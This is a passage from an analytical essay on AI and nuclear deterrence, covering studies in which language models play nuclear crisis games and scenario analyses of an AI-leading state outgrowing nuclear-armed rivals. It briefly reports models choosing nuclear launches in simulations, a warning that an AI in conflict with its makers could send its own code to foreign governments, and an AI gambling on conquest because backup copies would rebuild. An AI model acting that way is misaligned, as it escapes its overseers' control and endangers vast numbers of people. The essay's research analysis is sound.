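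The prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, presented the decision as an academic game and did not mention civilians. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Claude Sonnet's launch rate for a winning state fell from 40 per cent in English to zero in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. None of these rates is good evidence that the models have a settled attitude towards nuclear war.

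Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different design. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with real countries as the decision-makers, and asked each question five times. The models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

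On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is poor evidence that weak states rely more on nuclear threats, because the rates for Israel and India, which also have small arsenals, were close to the American one. The models may have been repeating what they had learned about each country's doctrine and reputation. Their answers were also unstable, and all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions.

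GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in every English-language run of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 9 of its 14 games in Payne's study, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. The model was the same, so most of that variation must come from the scenarios, rules and permitted answers. Newer models may behave differently.

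Simulations like these are therefore poor evidence of how human leaders would treat a nuclear-armed rival. They are better evidence of the advice governments might get from AI, or of how an AI leader might act. Even then, officials would have to test the actual system under realistic conditions, because a model that was restrained in one setting could recommend a nuclear strike in another.

### Testing a deterrent directly

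The bargaining games can use small stakes because the theories they test concern the relative size of gains and losses, which a researcher can reproduce with a few dollars. But losing $5 does not give a student the fear a president would have of losing a city, and that fear could make real leaders either more cautious or more inclined to strike first.

More importantly, none of these studies put a dominant player against a rival that could reliably retaliate after being attacked. The experiments support the claims that shifting power encourages early attacks, that the prospect of heavy losses in war discourages them, and that an advantage the other side cannot counter tempts its holder to strike. They do not test whether a dominant power would keep pressing a rival that could still ruin it, or how much of the rival's arsenal would have to survive an attack to make it stop.

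Researchers could test this with a small change to the arms-race game. They could offer the stronger player a prize for disarming the weaker one, and give the weaker player some chance of retaliating, perhaps 1 per cent in some games and 50 per cent in others. If strikes fell sharply even at 1 per cent, a rival might be safe with a very unreliable deterrent. If they fell only when retaliation was likely, the leader's improving weapons would endanger the rival much sooner. Researchers could also let the stronger player make smaller demands, to see whether it settled for those when a strike was too risky.

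## Scenario studies of a leader that outgrows its rivals

A state far ahead in AI might dominate a nuclear-armed rival without attacking its arsenal. It could become so rich, and supply so much of what other countries needed, that the rival's warheads protected only a small and unimportant part of the world. No country has used AI to do this, so the evidence comes from scenario studies, in which writers make assumptions about future technology and work out what would follow. These studies can show what such dominance would require, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is.

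Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, distinguish subnuclear dominance from a strategic monopoly on power. A state with subnuclear dominance would win any contest short of nuclear war, but its rivals would keep their deterrents. With a strategic monopoly, it could reshape world affairs as it liked, because even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer resist it. Subnuclear dominance roughly corresponds to leading a weakly multipolar order, and a strategic monopoly to being a singleton. A leader that outgrew everyone would certainly have subnuclear dominance, but it is much less clear that this dominance would ever become a monopoly.

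### Two economies growing apart

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the first nuclear weapons. The Industrial Revolution is a closer comparison for a leader that outgrows its rivals, because its advantage would come from years of faster growth. If two economies started out equal and the leader's grew by 30 per cent a year while the rival's grew by 3 per cent, the leader's would be about ten times as large after a decade.

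| | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| After 10 years | 13.8 | 1.3 | 91% |
| After 20 years | 190.0 | 1.8 | 99% |

No large economy has grown by 30 per cent a year for long. China grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades. If a leader did grow by 30 per cent a year for 20 years, its rival's output would still have risen by 81 per cent over the same period, so the rival could afford its existing missiles more easily than before. But the leader could match the rival's entire output with less than 1 per cent of its own.

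The rival would keep some of its rights and lose others, depending on what had protected them.

| Right | What protects it | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse invasion or disarmament | Weapons that would survive an attack | Kept for as long as they would survive |
| To set its own taxes and laws | The same weapons, and not relying on the leader for essentials | Kept, but risky to use if it relies on the leader |
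| To protect its allies | Ships, aircraft and money | Mostly lost |
| To bargain over trade | Having something the leader wants | Mostly lost |
| To claim resources in space | Being able to get there | Lost unless the leader agrees |

The leader would have 99 per cent of the two countries' output but could not tax the rival's citizens or stop its government from threatening a nuclear attack. IAPS counts China as almost completely disempowered if either the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. By that standard, the rival in the example would be disempowered even though it kept its government and arsenal. A rival that expected this would have a motive for sabotage while the gap was growing, even if the leader had never threatened it.

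### Whether a lead would keep widening

The example assumes that the two growth rates differ. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines why they might differ. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. Davidson argues that AGI could break this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. The growth rate itself would then rise. He models this with the formula

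Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment equals k times current output, so a bigger economy always grows faster than a smaller one.

For example, let k be 0.03 per year, and let two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. They initially grow at 6 and 3 per cent a year. The larger country's share of their combined output rises from 67 per cent to 78 per cent after 10 years and 92 per cent after 15. Soon after year 16, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe growth until resources or technology limit it.

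Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. AI researchers expect more. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half the participants in a 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But faster invention does not necessarily bring faster growth. Fearon points out, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, that a brilliant design still needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.

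Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, so if the United States had 25 per cent of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely stop trading with the rest. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share above half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70 per cent. (A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

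A bloc might hesitate to leave everyone else behind, because some of its members could be left behind next. In Davidson's illustration, 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25. According to Dialogue Review's summary, Bostrom expects this fear of splitting to restrain human coalitions. Davidson thinks that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

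Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had estimated that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since come to think that faster doubling is more plausible, but the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in.

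### Suppliers, imitators and spies

No country today makes everything it needs to keep growing. Advanced chips depend on work done in different countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the company ASML makes essential machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and he suggests that dominance might be worth a few weeks of slower growth.

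That is true only if growth is extremely fast. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would need just over four years to recover from losing two thirds of its output. One that doubled every year would need about 19 months. An elected government would find it very hard to survive either recovery period. Davidson therefore thinks gradual separation is more plausible, or a deal in which the leader keeps trading because everyone knows it could stop.

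Much of this leverage belongs to countries without nuclear weapons. If the United States leads, the Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers are its partners, while Russia and North Korea make little that the United States could not replace. China has both nuclear weapons and economic leverage, since it refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted exports of them in 2025. Its arsenal makes this leverage more secure, because a leader could seize a defenceless country's mines but would have to buy from a nuclear-armed country or find a substitute. Finding a substitute might take years, so economic leverage, like an arsenal, may give a rival time.

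Copying is a more lasting obstacle for the leader. Countries behind the frontier can often grow quickly because others have already done the difficult research. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by adopting American training methods. A rival can take apart the leader's robots or train its own models on answers from AI services the leader sells. American companies would also want to sell AI services to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in existing German factories, which leaves Germany with the robots.

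The effect depends on how soon the rival catches up. In the first example, if the rival copies everything after some delay, the leader's share stops rising once the rival also grows at 30 per cent a year.

| Delay before the rival catches up | Leader's permanent share |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 56% |
| 5 years | 76% |
| 10 years | 91% |

An 80,000 Hours interview with Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment raises the possibility that companies would have only four months to sell an exclusive frontier model before someone undercut it with an open one. If everything else spread as quickly, no power would outgrow its rivals. But IAPS notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it had the same models.

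Espionage might also become less useful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that once AI systems do all the research inside a data centre, no human will know the important secrets, so foreign governments will have nobody to recruit. The commenter thought that even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument about espionage assumes that the AI systems keep the secrets, but Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Lukas Gloor that an AI in conflict with its makers could send its own code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments.

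Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group might make that effort after a coup, but he thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing chip export controls to leave authoritarian countries behind.

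This weakens one of the main attractions of the growth route, that the leader does not have to act aggressively. A government that withheld the most valuable technology in history from a nuclear-armed rival would be doing what Monteiro warned against.

### Space and essential supplies

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, since the others would see how much they stood to lose. Even a division in proportion to output could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90 per cent of world output when the resources were divided, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still have only a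 tenth of the resources.

The United States may already be well placed. In a Forethought discussion, Avi Parrack and Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the country about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

Nuclear threats would do little to stop a leader from outgrowing its rivals in space. Few would believe that a rival would sacrifice its cities over an asteroid, and no single launch would look like an attack on its survival. Its missiles might do a great deal of damage to satellites in low orbit, but equipment much farther away would be harder to hit. A rival would do best to object early, but at that point the loss would still seem theoretical.

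On Earth, the leader could instead control its rivals by making them depend on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the 2026 LessWrong essay that argues for delay, predicts that the smaller nuclear powers would become vassals this way, citing China's influence over North Korea through coal and food. But North Korea built its nuclear arsenal while depending on China and has kept it. China may not have pressed as hard as it could have, because it does not want its neighbor's government to collapse. A more distant leader might be less careful.

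A dominant country could take a gentler approach and offer its rivals something valuable in return for obedience. Dialogue Review's summary of Bostrom's book describes a hypothetical digital version of the Baruch Plan, in which a dominant country persuades the others to give up their AI for the sake of global unity. A country that accepted might keep its warheads for a while but would lose its best means of modernising them.

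### Persuasion and small demands

After disarming strikes and defences, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a third way around a deterrent, which it calls "escalation management". The leader takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a nuclear war, and uses AI to influence how the rival's government sees each one. For example, the United States might build up overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan and use propaganda to convince the Chinese elite that a war over the island would end in a humiliating defeat. The leader might also slow the rival's industry and military research with deniable automated attacks, which would widen its lead and make the next demand easier.

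According to the essay, nobody can easily predict which demand will provoke a war. That may depend on domestic politics or a ruler's sense of honour, and a government might put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Suppose that a rival will go to war once its total losses reach some level between 20 and 80, and the leader considers every level in that range equally likely. Each demand adds 3 to the rival's losses. When those losses stand at 20, the next demand carries a 5 per cent risk of war. If the rival has still not gone to war at 50, the same demand carries a 10 per cent risk, and at 71 the risk is one in three. A long record of successful demands could therefore make the leader confident just as the risk of war was rising.

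If the leader gains 3 from each demand and would lose 100 in a war, the largest risk it should run is 3/103, or about 3 per cent, so it should stop at 20. Better knowledge of the rival's limit would let it go further, which is why, according to the essay, this strategy needs AI that can accurately simulate or manipulate foreign leaders.

As evidence that AI is already persuasive, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But a government deciding whether to give up its independence would have more time and better advice than most people an AI tries to persuade. The essay tentatively predicts that AI persuasion will work very well on people without AI help and much less well on people with it, because a trusted adviser arguing for the truth has an advantage. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make a huge majority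 believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. That might still help the leader, since a divided government could find it harder to agree that the time had come to resist.

### Whether a deterrent only buys time

The essay's main argument is based on the speed of invention. Intercontinental missiles did not overturn deterrence during the Cold War because their components arrived gradually and each side could adapt. If the United States had suddenly had a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. AI that automated military research could produce a jump at least that large.

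A deterrent would still make the leader hesitate. A state with good AI of its own could use the delay to build weapons that are harder to find or stop. Those weapons would bring another delay, and the cycle would repeat until the pace of invention slowed. A state without comparable AI could do much less with the first delay. The essay therefore argues that China would probably keep its deterrent even if the United States won the race to AGI. It predicts that Russia would lose its economic influence first and eventually its security, unless a country such as China supplied it with computing power and advanced models.

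Fearon, by contrast, argues that wealth does not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed one. In his view, even a state with a radically more efficient arms industry could not take over North Korea, or even coerce it much. Better AI might help more against opponents without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

In the earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy accepted that AI might create forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons. But he said that attempts to coerce nuclear-armed states with sanctions, information campaigns and cyberattacks had an extremely mixed record, "to put it very generously". He added that the United States had lost to opponents without nuclear weapons in Vietnam and Afghanistan, despite its unquestioned technological superiority.

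The essay answers that the leader can wait for the rival's political system to fail instead of invading. Its example is the Soviet Union, whose costly arms race with a richer opponent contributed to its collapse. The Soviet Union did lose its empire without a military defeat, but its deterrent survived. Russia inherited the arsenal and later used it to keep NATO out of the war in Ukraine. For a collapse to produce a singleton, the successor would have to give up its weapons, and a frightened new government might value them even more than the old one did.

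So economic decline alone probably would not end a rival's deterrent. The essay's forecast for Russia also requires the leader's technology to overcome an arsenal that is no longer improving, which depends on who is right in the dispute between Fearon and Pimpale over disarming strikes. Time favours the leader here because, although decoys and hidden launchers are cheap, a state 20 years behind may not know which sensors it is hiding from. The argument that deterrents only delay a dominant power is therefore fairly strong for an isolated country with no AI industry, if the leader's technology keeps improving for decades. It is weak for China, and it does not show how long the delay would last, even though a delay of 50 years would matter a great deal to everyone alive at the start of it.

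### Leaders who fear losses less

A leader's values affect how long it is willing to wait, and Bostrom expects an AI to gamble more readily than a human government would. Suppose a leader can attack its last rivals. Success would give it all the world's resources, and failure would leave it with 1 per cent. The table shows the chance of success it would need for the attack to be worthwhile if it valued every percentage point equally, and if it valued every doubling of its share equally, a common way to represent caution.

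| Leader's share before attacking | Values every percentage point equally | Values every doubling equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

An incautious leader with half the world's resources would attack at much worse odds than a cautious one would. But as either leader outgrows the rest, attacking becomes less attractive because there is less left to win. IAPS similarly distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from what it calls an overwhelming one, which would let the leader get its way while giving up almost nothing. A country with only a decisive advantage might leave China alone, because a confrontation would use up resources it could invest in its own growth and would sacrifice the gains from trade.

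The reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* who suggested that an AI could accept losing 99 per cent of its own side assumed that the surviving copies would rebuild. If an AI with 90 per cent of the world's resources expected to recover to 80 per cent after a failed attack, it would need only a 50 per cent chance of success to justify attacking, instead of 90 per cent. It could also press small demands much further. In the earlier example, a leader that would lose 20 instead of 100 in a war could accept a 13 per cent risk at each step, and would keep making demands until the rival's losses were close to 60.

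But backups are useless without working computers. IAPS notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics and power grids across the United States and set AI development back by years. If an AI depended on a few chip factories, the threat of retaliation might deter it almost as much as it deters a government, until the AI had dispersed the factories.

The essay's author replied that how large a lead a state needs before it would attack depends on how much it has to lose. A democracy would have to be almost certain of escaping retaliation, whereas a dictatorship might accept more damage. The author also worries that automation could make any government care less about its citizens, since it would no longer need them to run the economy or fight. The author thinks the most likely result is more brinkmanship over things like the surface of the Moon, with a greater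 chance of accidental war, rather than a deliberate war of conquest.

### A safe but powerless nuclear enclave

Suppose the leader outgrows everyone, takes most of the solar system's resources and leaves one nuclear-armed country alone. That country governs itself and nobody dares to invade it, but it has less than 1 per cent of world output and no say in anything beyond its borders.

By most ordinary measures of power, this world is unipolar. Monteiro would still count the enclave as a major power because it can defend itself, but it could not form a balancing coalition or protect anyone else. Under Bostrom's definition, though, the leader is not a singleton as long as the enclave can destroy its cities. The order is multipolar only in the weak sense that one other government can still refuse the leader's demands.

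That refusal could matter a great deal to the enclave's residents, who might keep a political system that had disappeared everywhere else. Other exceptions might also emerge. Fearon expects AI to make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons available to more states and small groups, so more people could be able to hurt a leader even after its economy had far outgrown all others.

How much the enclave's deterrent matters would depend on where the leader kept what it valued. If the leader's people and industry were still mostly on Earth, a few dozen warheads could ruin it, and it would have to treat the enclave with care. If nearly all of them were far out in space, the same warheads could destroy only a small part of what it had. The leader might then meet Bostrom's definition while leaving the arsenal intact, because an attack would no longer threaten its supremacy. It could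 probably impose taxes or new borders on the enclave, which would be safe mainly because the leader did not think coercing it was worth the trouble.
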